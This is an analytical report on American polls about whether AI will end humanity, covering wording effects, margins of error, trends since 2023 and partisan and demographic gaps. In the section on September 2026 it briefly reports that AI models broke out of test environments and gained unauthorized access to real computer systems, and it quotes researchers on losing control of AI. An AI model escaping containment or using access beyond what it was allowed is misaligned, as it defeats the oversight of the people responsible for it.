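The results also depend on how a poll treats people without an opinion. Leaving out the 15% who gave Public First no answer would raise the "almost certain" share from 17% to 20%, and the share who saw at least a moderate risk from 63% to 74%. Many more people than that can choose "not sure" when it is offered, even on a familiar subject. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked in October 2025 whether the American economy was in a recession, and 38% said they were not sure, a larger share than said yes or than said no. If people have no way to say they don't know, some who answer a question about human extinction will surely be guessing.

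### Ten years or forever

A question without a date should produce higher figures than one about the next decade, and simple arithmetic shows how much higher they could be. If the chance of extinction in any one decade is *p*, and it stays the same from decade to decade, then the chance that it happens within *n* decades is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rethink Priorities objected to YouGov's 2023 question because someone who considers AI quite safe for the rest of their own life could still call it very likely to end humanity someday. If the chance of AI ending humanity were 2% per decade, for example, the total chance would be about 10% over fifty years, 18% over a century and 87% over a thousand years.

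Rethink Priorities and YouGov surveyed Americans in the same month, so a change in opinion can explain little of the difference between their results. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 9% saw at least a moderate likelihood that AI would end humanity within ten years, and 22% within fifty years. YouGov found 44%, but it set no time limit and offered different answers, and there is no way to tell how much each of these contributed to the higher figure.

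There is also evidence that people don't do this arithmetic. Before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked respondents how likely the human race was to end within various periods. For the next decade, 18% said it was at least somewhat likely, and for the next thousand years, 51% did. The share less than tripled for a period a hundred times longer, whereas at a constant 2% risk per decade, the probability itself would grow more than fortyfold. Some people surely expect the danger to pass if humanity survives the next few decades, which would justify a smaller increase. But many are probably expressing a general sense of how precarious things are, which they adjust only a little when the period changes.

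About a third as many people expected extinction from any cause within ten years as within a thousand. A sizeable minority therefore see the danger as close, which suggests that fears about the remote future explain only part of the 44%.

### Naming the threat

Mentioning a specific threat can make the end of humanity seem more likely. In the same YouGov poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 51% expected extinction from any cause in the next thousand years. It seems unlikely that the different time frames explain the gap, because many people would have to expect a nuclear war to kill everyone, but only after a thousand years. Another 19% were unsure about the next thousand years, which is just enough to fill the gap, but it would be odd for people who are unsure whether humanity will end to think nuclear weapons are likely to end it.

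YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about concern, with slightly fewer people concerned about human extinction in general than about extinction caused by AI. It attributed the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. A specific scenario seems more likely because it is easier to imagine.

The figures for other threats are a further reason not to read "somewhat likely" as "more likely than not". Besides the 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% of respondents considered an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 44% said the same of AI, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. The percentages add up to 237, so respondents on average considered more than two of the five causes at least somewhat likely. But humanity can end only once, so at most one cause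 can have a probability above 50% unless causes overlap, as they would if an AI launched nuclear weapons.

Some respondents may instead have estimated how likely each event would be to wipe out humanity *if it happened*. A high figure for nuclear weapons would then be reasonable and involve no contradiction. For AI, it would mean that 44% thought a hostile or uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity, which is a much weaker claim than that it probably will.

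The October 2025 survey has a similar problem. According to Android Central, 61% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". According to SmarterArticles, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. These shares add up to 124%, so if the same people judged both statements, at least 24% considered both likely. By the same calculation, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity.

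Both statements in each pair could be true. A computer virus can escape control without being intelligent, and a mediocre AI could do terrible damage if someone connected it to enough weapons. But a more natural explanation is that many people judge each statement separately and say "somewhat likely" to anything that sounds plausible. If so, the 53% includes people who find the destruction of humanity plausible but don't really expect it.

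### Destruction and extinction

"Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "cause human extinction". Some people may take it to mean the collapse of civilization, or a world in which machines have taken over everything that makes life worth living. This may explain some of the gap between Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and The Argument's 27%, but probably not most of it, because a question that clearly describes everyone's death can also get a high figure. YouGov's 2023 question about the end of the human race was as clear as any, and 44% still answered that it was at least somewhat likely. No pollster in the table tested the effect directly by varying only this wording.

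Asking about a clearly milder outcome does seem to change the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it "very likely" that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards. That is about three times the 17% who told YouGov in 2023 that AI was very likely to end the human race. But significant harm includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, and the question excluded futures in which AI is developed with proper safeguards, so the result cannot show how many people actually expect either harm or extinction.

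### Has the expectation grown?

YouGov's two polls provide the best available comparison over time. The share of people who thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end or destroy humanity rose from 44% in April 2023 to 53% in October 2025. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference a little over 4, so the 9-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But YouGov changed the wording from ending the human race to destroying humanity, and in 2023 it asked about AI alongside eight other threats. The view has probably become more common, but these changes make it uncertain by how much.

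On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles. Public First began interviews for its September poll five days later, while his warning was still being debated in the news. Some respondents may therefore have chosen a graver answer than they would have given in August. Without an earlier poll that used the same five answer options, nobody can tell how many did, or whether the effect lasted.

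### Do 17% of Americans really think extinction is almost certain?

Commentators have taken the 17% literally. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported that 17% "think our demise is 'almost certain'", while Landymore wrote that they were almost certain "that AI could wipe us all out". The second claim is weaker, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* kill everyone and still think that it probably won't. The two are easy to confuse because Public First asked about a risk, and "almost certain" is a strange way to describe a risk.

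The 2023 percentages allow a rough check. If 17% of people had then put the chance of extinction at 95%, they would have contributed 16 of the 26 points in the mean. If the lower half of the public averaged 5%, it would have contributed another 2.5 points, leaving about 7 for the remaining third. Everyone in that third gave at least the median of 15%, so fewer than one in ten members of the public could have answered 50%. This is possible but would be surprising, because 50% is a natural answer for anyone who is unsure. So probably fewer than 17% of people were nearly certain of extinction in 2023. Their share may have grown by 2026, and a question with a deadline of 2100 would miss anyone who expects extinction later.

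Careless answers cannot explain much of the figure. If a tenth of the sample had clicked at random on one of six answers, including "don't know", fewer than 2% of respondents would have chosen "almost certain" that way. More plausibly, some people chose it to show how strongly they felt. Someone angry at AI companies or alarmed by recent news may choose it without believing that the chance of human extinction is above 90%.

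Surveys could also understate these fears, since people may be embarrassed to admit that they expect the end of the world. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked its April 2023 respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people who hide an unpopular opinion may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who expressed that view themselves. Elsey and Moss note that respondents may have slightly understated their own fears, but may also have overestimated other people's. Either way, there is little sign that many more people hold this view than admit it.

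The 17% is best read as the share of Americans who, during a week of grave news, chose the most pessimistic answer offered. Probably fewer would put the probability above 90%, but none of these polls measures how many. A pollster could find out by asking people who answer "almost certain" for a percentage, and whether they mean that AI could destroy humanity or that it will.

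## How many people worry that AI will end humanity, and has the number grown?

YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 36% in late 2024 and 45% in April 2026, so worry was no more common in spring 2026 than three years earlier. Few other questions can show a trend, because most surveys capture opinion at a single moment, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out.

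### YouGov's question since 2023

The table shows six polls that asked the same question about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on ...".

| Interviews | Respondents | Very concerned (%) | Somewhat concerned (%) | Total (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19 | 27 | 46 | ±0.9 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18 | 28 | 46 | ±4.0 |
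| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | | | 36 | ±3.8 |
| March 2025 | | | | 37 | |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16 | 27 | 43 | ±3.8 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18 | 27 | 45 | ±3.8 |

The late 2024 figure comes from a MarketingProfs summary. The two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), which doesn't give the March sample size.

The margins allow for weighting. When weights average 1, the design effect is roughly 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.809 for the latest poll, so the design effect is 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65, which raises the basic margin of 3.0 points to the published 3.8. The table assumes the same design effect for the earlier polls. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so all of these margins are rough guides.

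YouGov ran its second poll of April 2023 partly because of feedback on the first. Just before the extinction question, respondents to the first poll had answered questions that might have alarmed them, about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the letter to after the extinction questions, and asked about eight other threats too. It also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who called this impossible. The total who were concerned was again 46%. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out, but nothing suggests that the order of the questions produced the original result.

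In April 2026 the question was the last of the thirty that YouGov published, after others about deepfakes, job losses and AI's use of deadly force. If such questions make people more worried, the 45% is slightly too high for a fair comparison with 2023.

### Which changes are real?

The margin of error for the difference between the April 2023 poll of 20,810 people and the late 2024 poll is √(0.9² + 3.8²), or about 3.9 points. The table compares this margin, and those for other pairs of polls, with the change in the share who were concerned. The margins involving the March 2025 poll are based on the assumption that its sample was about as large as the one in June.

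| Period | Change (points) | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to late 2024 | −10 | 3.9 |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 5.4 |
| March to June 2025 | +6 | 5.4 |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | +2 | 5.4 |
| Late 2024 to April 2026 | +9 | 5.4 |
| April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 3.9 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the fall after April 2023 or the recovery between late 2024 and April 2026. It's less clear whether chance could explain the increase YouGov reported from March to June 2025. YouGov rounds its percentages, so the unrounded change between the two samples could have been anything from 5 to 7 points, and 5 would be within the margin of error.

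Averaging pairs of polls gives a firmer answer because it reduces the sampling error. The late 2024 and March 2025 polls average 36.5%, while the June 2025 and April 2026 polls average 44%. The margin of error for this 7.5-point difference is about 3.8 points.

YouGov's questions about other harms also suggest that the 2025 increase was real. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, reduced creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. This rise alone is weak evidence, because a sample with too many worried people would raise all four figures. But YouGov asked about the same harms again in April 2026, and with new respondents each share was within a point of its June level. Two samples are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

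Concern only returned to its 2023 level, which may have been unusually high. YouGov ran its first poll shortly after the open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development. If the letter frightened people, the series began near a peak, and some of the later fall was a return to normal. The size of this effect can't be measured without a poll from before the letter.

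Concern may have risen further since April 2026. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. These figures leave out moderates, so they don't give an overall share. But if liberals make up a quarter of adults and nobody else's views changed, the 19-point rise among liberals would add about 5 points to the total, bringing it to about 51%.

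### What does it mean to be concerned?

Concern can reflect how bad an event would be as well as how likely it seems, so someone who thinks AI almost certainly won't kill everyone could still tell YouGov they are "very concerned". A commenter in the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* expected this ambiguity to raise reported concern slightly.

In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, most people's concern about a threat depended on more than how bad extinction would be. All nine threats in the poll were possible causes of extinction, so people who considered only how bad it would be would have been about equally concerned about each one. But 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and 25% about an alien invasion. For six of the nine threats, YouGov's article also gives the share of people who thought the threat was at least somewhat likely to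 wipe out humanity.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely (%) | At least somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70 | 66 |
| World war | 67 | 66 |
| Act of God | 62 | 42 |
| AI | 44 | 46 |
| Global inability to have children | 36 | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 25 |

People were mostly more concerned about threats they thought were more likely. The exception was an act of God, which many people thought likely but fewer were concerned about, perhaps because some believers don't fear it or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

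In the April 2026 survey, too, respondents must have considered how likely or how close each harm seemed, not only how bad it would be. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, though it is surely worse than any of the fifteen other harms that YouGov asked about. For those harms, the share who were very concerned ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for misleading deepfakes.

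Still, some people express concern about almost any threat a pollster mentions. In the April 2023 poll, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats, including aliens. These people account for up to 10 of the 46 percentage points for AI, although some of them may have had well-thought-out reasons to worry about all nine.

The ambiguity matters less when YouGov repeats the question, because if it adds a few points to every poll, the difference between polls stays the same. The ten-point fall between 2023 and 2024 probably doesn't reflect a change in how bad people thought extinction would be, since it would be just as bad in either year. It more plausibly reflects a change in how likely extinction seemed or how much people were thinking about it.

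People can use their survey answers to send a message, and that message can change over time. A voter who has come to dislike AI companies might choose "very concerned" to support tighter regulation, without thinking extinction any more likely than before. A rise in concern is therefore good evidence that people have become more uneasy about AI, but weaker evidence that more of them expect it to end humanity.

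### Why did Quinnipiac find so much more concern?

In the Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The share who were very or somewhat concerned, 73%, is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure from April.

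The wording probably explains much of this gap. A person can be concerned that something could potentially threaten human survival without expecting anyone to die from it. Few people would deny that nuclear weapons threaten human survival just because they expect humanity to survive. YouGov's question instead mentions the possibility that AI *will* end the human race. Quinnipiac's phrase "future AI systems" could also lead people to imagine machines much more powerful than those they know.

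YouGov's "not sure" option can explain only part of the gap between the two polls. In YouGov's poll, 18% chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents didn't choose a degree of concern. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and about 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap to about 20 points. Even if everyone who was unsure had told YouGov they were concerned, the total would have been only 63%. The option also probably doesn't explain why Quinnipiac found more than twice as many people who were *very* concerned, since someone who is unsure whether to worry would rarely choose the strongest answer.

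In another survey, between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology", rather than AI, would cause the end of the human race. In total, 41% were concerned, including 14% who were very concerned. Because AI is a technology, this share should have been at least as high as the share worried about AI. It was 4 points lower than the figure for AI a month later, but the margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 points, so the true shares could easily have been equal.

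Naming AI therefore seems to make little difference when the rest of the question stays the same. This suggests that the word "AI" doesn't greatly inflate the YouGov series, and that something else explains Quinnipiac's higher figure. But many respondents may have thought of AI when they read "a technology", so the comparison can't show how much they worry about other inventions. It also can't show what people mean by "concerned", because the word is equally ambiguous in both versions.

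The two polls also differed in timing and method. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone after a month of alarming news, while YouGov had surveyed its online panel in the spring. No poll separates the effect of the news from the effects of wording and method, so the 28-point difference doesn't measure how much concern grew.

### People or machines?

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that act on their own) doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity and 12% had no opinion. The 73% therefore isn't a count of people who fear that AI will turn against humanity.

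At least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but didn't name autonomous agents as their greater worry, even if everyone who did name them was among the 73%. Some of them may have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, which would threaten survival even if the AI followed its instructions. The 33% is not the total share who fear autonomous AI, because people who chose the other concern may also fear it. "Harm to humanity" also includes harms much less severe than extinction.

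YouGov's question doesn't make this distinction either. A person who expects a government to destroy the world with AI-controlled weapons could reasonably say that AI would be the cause, while another would blame the government. The polls are therefore better evidence of how many people are worried than of what they are worried will happen.

### The warnings of September 2026

Quinnipiac's poll followed a summer of bad news about AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

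On 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". He also said that things had gone quite well so far and that he didn't want to sound too much like a doomer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

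When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

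The next day, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without better alignment. In that case, he added, "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

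Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied this and said that he had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The US Defense Department rejected the extinction warning, according to the same headline.

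Coxon's post stood out for its reach, drawing more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. But one user can account for several views, and many users live outside the United States, so the count doesn't show how many American adults heard the warning.

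### Did the warnings change opinion?

Repeated polls do not clearly show whether more people now worry that AI will end humanity. When Quinnipiac University asked about harm in daily life, the results were almost the same in September as in March. But that question is a poor test of the warnings' effect, because someone who came to fear extinction in September could still find AI useful for work and homework and answer as before. YouGov, by contrast, reported from its poll of 18–21 September that concerns about AI were rising quickly, and the warnings may be part of the reason.

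Quinnipiac's 73% and the Public First poll of 13–15 September show how people felt after the warnings, but neither has an earlier result for comparison. YouGov's question about the end of the human race has an earlier result from April 2026. But YouGov compares its September results by ideology with 2023, so they can't isolate the effect of the warnings. Liberals could have become more worried at any time in those three years.

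Even a clear rise between April and late September could have several causes. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and the employees' statement all came in the summer. Americans had also been turning against AI over issues such as jobs and electricity bills. According to Lichtenberg, three polling and research organizations found that majorities began to oppose data centers in February and March 2026, months before Coxon resigned. That backlash may have raised concern by itself, and it may also have made people more willing to believe a later warning.

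Lichtenberg also suggests that the episode was partly an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others, who find it more plausible in turn. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones. A cascade could spread concern quickly, but it could also make agreement look wider than it is, since people who stay unconvinced may say nothing. Polls are useful because they also reach people who never post about AI.

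Polls of the usual size would detect only a large effect from the warnings. Suppose half of all adults heard the warnings and one in ten of those became newly concerned. The share of adults who are concerned would rise by 5 points, less than the 5.4-point margin of error for the difference between two YouGov polls of about 1,100 people. To detect a 3-point rise, YouGov would need about 3,500 respondents in each poll.

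A better test would be to question the same people before and after such an event and ask whether they had heard about it. Pollsters can no longer do this for September 2026 unless they happened to interview a suitable group in August. They could still show Coxon's warning to a random half of a new sample and compare the two halves' answers, although many respondents would already know about it. This would measure the effect of reading the warning once, which may be smaller than the effect of hearing about it from friends and politicians for a week.

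The effect may also have been temporary. YouGov found 46% concerned in 2023, soon after the technology leaders' open letter, and 36% twenty months later.

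## Who expects harm, in the United States and in other countries?

Among Americans, worry about AI ending humanity varies little by sex or age. The clearest divide is political. In 2023 liberals were no more worried than conservatives, but by September 2026 they were much more worried. In other countries, pollsters have often asked what AI will do to the nation or its economy, but seldom what it will do to humanity.

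### Sex, age, education and income

The table breaks down the answers to YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, from its spring 2026 survey of 1,099 adult citizens. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

| Group | Respondents | Concerned (%) | Not concerned (%) | Not sure (%) | Concerned, of those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 533 | 45 | 40 | 16 | 53 |
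| Women | 565 | 46 | 35 | 20 | 57 |
| Aged 18–29 | 282 | 43 | 35 | 22 | 55 |
| Aged 30–44 | 295 | 43 | 38 | 19 | 53 |
| Aged 45–64 | 312 | 48 | 36 | 16 | 57 |
| Aged 65 and over | 209 | 44 | 41 | 15 | 52 |
| No college degree | 711 | 46 | 32 | 22 | 59 |
| College degree | 387 | 43 | 48 | 10 | 47 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 49 | 32 | 20 | 60 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 254 | 43 | 46 | 11 | 48 |
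| Democrats | 362 | 52 | 36 | 12 | 59 |
| Independents | 427 | 38 | 40 | 22 | 49 |
| Republicans | 309 | 48 | 35 | 17 | 58 |

Total concern differs by at most 6 points across sex, age, education and income groups. The groups are so small that the margin of error for a difference is between 8 and 12 points, so none of these gaps is good evidence of a real difference.

The total doesn't show it, but responses differed by education. People without a degree were twice as likely as graduates to be unsure. Among those who had an opinion, people without a degree were 12 points more likely to be concerned, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The gap between low and high earners was about as large. With this many comparisons, a gap of this size will sometimes appear by chance, and the income result adds little independent support because graduates tend to earn more. But the pattern fits what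 GovAI found eight years earlier.

GovAI used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each trait of its 2,000 respondents was related to support for developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), holding the other traits constant. Men were more supportive than women, people with family incomes above $100,000 were more supportive than those with less than $30,000, and people with computer science or programming experience were more supportive than those without it. Republicans were more supportive than independents but did not differ clearly from Democrats.

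Zhang and Dafoe thought the result for women noteworthy because some writers had claimed that mainly men worry about advanced AI. One version of the claim they cite attributes men's worry to evolutionary psychology. The other attributes it to privilege, on the grounds that men are free to think about distant dangers if biased algorithms do not harm them today.

The regression is indirect evidence against this claim, because it predicts support for building HLMI rather than fear of it. A woman might oppose HLMI because she expects it to take her job. YouGov's question is more direct, and its results also contradict the claim, with 46% of women and 45% of men concerned. But they give no reason to think women fear extinction more than men do. The sexes differ much more over AI in general. In the same survey, 39% of men but only 23% of women expected AI's effects on society to be positive.

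GovAI ran a second regression on support for HLMI that also held constant people's support for AI in general. In this regression, graduates were *less* supportive of HLMI than other people, and people aged 73 or over were more supportive. Graduates may distinguish more sharply between the AI they use and a machine that could replace them.

Age matters for some questions about AI, but polls disagree about which end of the age range is gloomier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. But in a Pew survey of 3,488 adults that June, the oldest group was the most uneasy about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026)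 gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65 and over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The two polls are compatible if many older people dislike having AI in their own lives but don't expect it to damage the country. Young people have changed the most. Their concern rose 16 points in two years, which cut the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 20 points to 4. Over the same period, concern fell 9 points among people aged 50–64, so national totals don't show these opposite changes.

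### Technical background and use of AI

Americans who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as adults in general that a technology will end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Among those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned about this, compared with 41% of all adults. This is consistent with GovAI's finding that programmers were more favourable to high-level machine intelligence, because someone can want a technology built and still worry about it. But people who have worked in the industry include those in sales and accounting, so the question is a crude test of technical knowledge.

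Surveys give conflicting results on whether people who use AI are more worried about it than people who don't. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

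Part of the explanation is that these are different questions. A frequent user may find AI so capable that it seems both good for the economy and dangerous to humanity. Frequent users have also changed since spring 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and many of them were probably enthusiasts who followed the debate about AI's dangers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, when 27% of Americans used AI every day. These daily users were about as worried about AI in general as all adults were (48% against 50%).

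People who expect harm may avoid AI, so Annenberg's gap between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI makes people hopeful. There is a hint of this in Annenberg's two 2026 surveys. Almost all of the summer respondents had also taken part in the spring, and the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the surveys. The share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among non-users, but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. If some pessimists had stopped using AI, non-users as a group would have become more pessimistic and the remaining users less so, without anyone changing their mind.

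### How well do these traits predict concern?

Even taken together, such traits are weak predictors of how worried a given person is. In a study described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 issues, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence, and averaged each person's answers. The study then used a regression to try to predict this average from twelve traits, including age, sex, education, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of political outlook.

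The model explained 8% of the variance in concern. Knowing all twelve traits could reduce the typical error in guessing a person's score by only about 4%, since √(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96. Only two traits had a statistically significant and non-negligible link with concern. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who called themselves more spiritual were slightly more concerned than those who called themselves less spiritual.

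Random noise probably doesn't explain such a weak result. Averaging 16 answers removes much of the noise, and the answers were well correlated, with a single underlying factor accounting for about half of their variance. People do seem to differ in how much AI worries them in general, but the difference isn't mainly between demographic groups.

A regression with three overlapping measures of politics can make each one look unimportant, because they account for much of the same variation. But Travis M. also checked each issue separately and found that more conservative people were slightly less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Political outlook had no notable link with concern about the other 14 issues. The study is small and did not cover extinction, so it can't rule out a political gap in fears of extinction.

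### How the political gap opened

Between YouGov's 2023 and September 2026 polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, the margin of error for the change among them would be about 11 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Polls between those dates help to show when the gap opened:

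| Poll | What the figures measure | Left (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42 | Conservatives 45 | −3 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Negative impact on the United States | Democrats 45 | Republicans 38 | 7 |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concern about "a technology" ending humanity | Democrats 46 | Republicans 37 | 9 |
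| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | Democrats 52 | Republicans 48 | 4 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the United States | Democrats 41 | Republicans 36 | 5 |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Harris voters 70 | Trump voters 60 | 10 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61 | Conservatives 44 | 17 |
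| Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | Democrats 53 | Republicans 29 | 24 |

The three largest gaps all come from September, which suggests that the divide widened late, but the change was less sudden than it looks in the table. Ideological groups usually differ more than parties do, because both parties include moderates. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is therefore not directly comparable with the 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the spring. "Very serious" is also a stronger answer than "somewhat concerned", and perhaps more Republicans than Democrats see a risk but would not call it very serious. YouGov put independents at 45% on that question, closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

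The spring polls support the view that AI was not yet a partisan issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a different question, which asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

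The 65-point gap mostly reflects what people think of Trump and Harris, so Annenberg's question about AI's impact on the country is better evidence. The parties differed on it by 7 points in the spring, roughly the margin of error, and by 5 in the summer. Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust with AI. In the NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 20% preferred the Republicans on the issue, 19% preferred the Democrats, and 33% thought both parties were inadequate, according to The Washington Times.

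In October, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) still described worries about AI as crossing party lines. That can be true even if the gap between the parties is growing. In September, 60% of Trump voters told Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a clear majority, though 10 points below the figure for Harris voters.

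### Why did liberals become more worried?

One possible reason is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. The Express Tribune reports that Trump has made AI an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, so Democrats may have come to see AI as his project. The best evidence for this comes from Rutgers, which asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. A change of president explains these opposite shifts much better than a general loss of trust in AI, which would have lowered confidence in both parties.

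But this explanation works less well for fears of extinction. If conservatives had followed Trump's lead, fewer of them should have been concerned in 2026 than in 2023, but their share fell by just one point. Perhaps the warnings from AI researchers in September raised conservatives' concern as much as Trump's remarks lowered it, but checking this would require an August poll that asked the same question and reported the answers by ideology.

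The warnings could have persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The timing fits the large gaps in September but not the Rutgers results, because that survey ended more than a month before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The warnings therefore probably widened an existing divide over who benefits from AI and extended it to whether humanity will survive.

Differences in AI use can explain very little of the gap in pessimism between very liberal and very conservative people. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal people and 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly. Even if regular use lowered the share of people who are pessimistic by the full 25 points that separate heavy users from non-users in Annenberg's summer survey, this 10-point difference in use would produce a gap of only 2.5 points.

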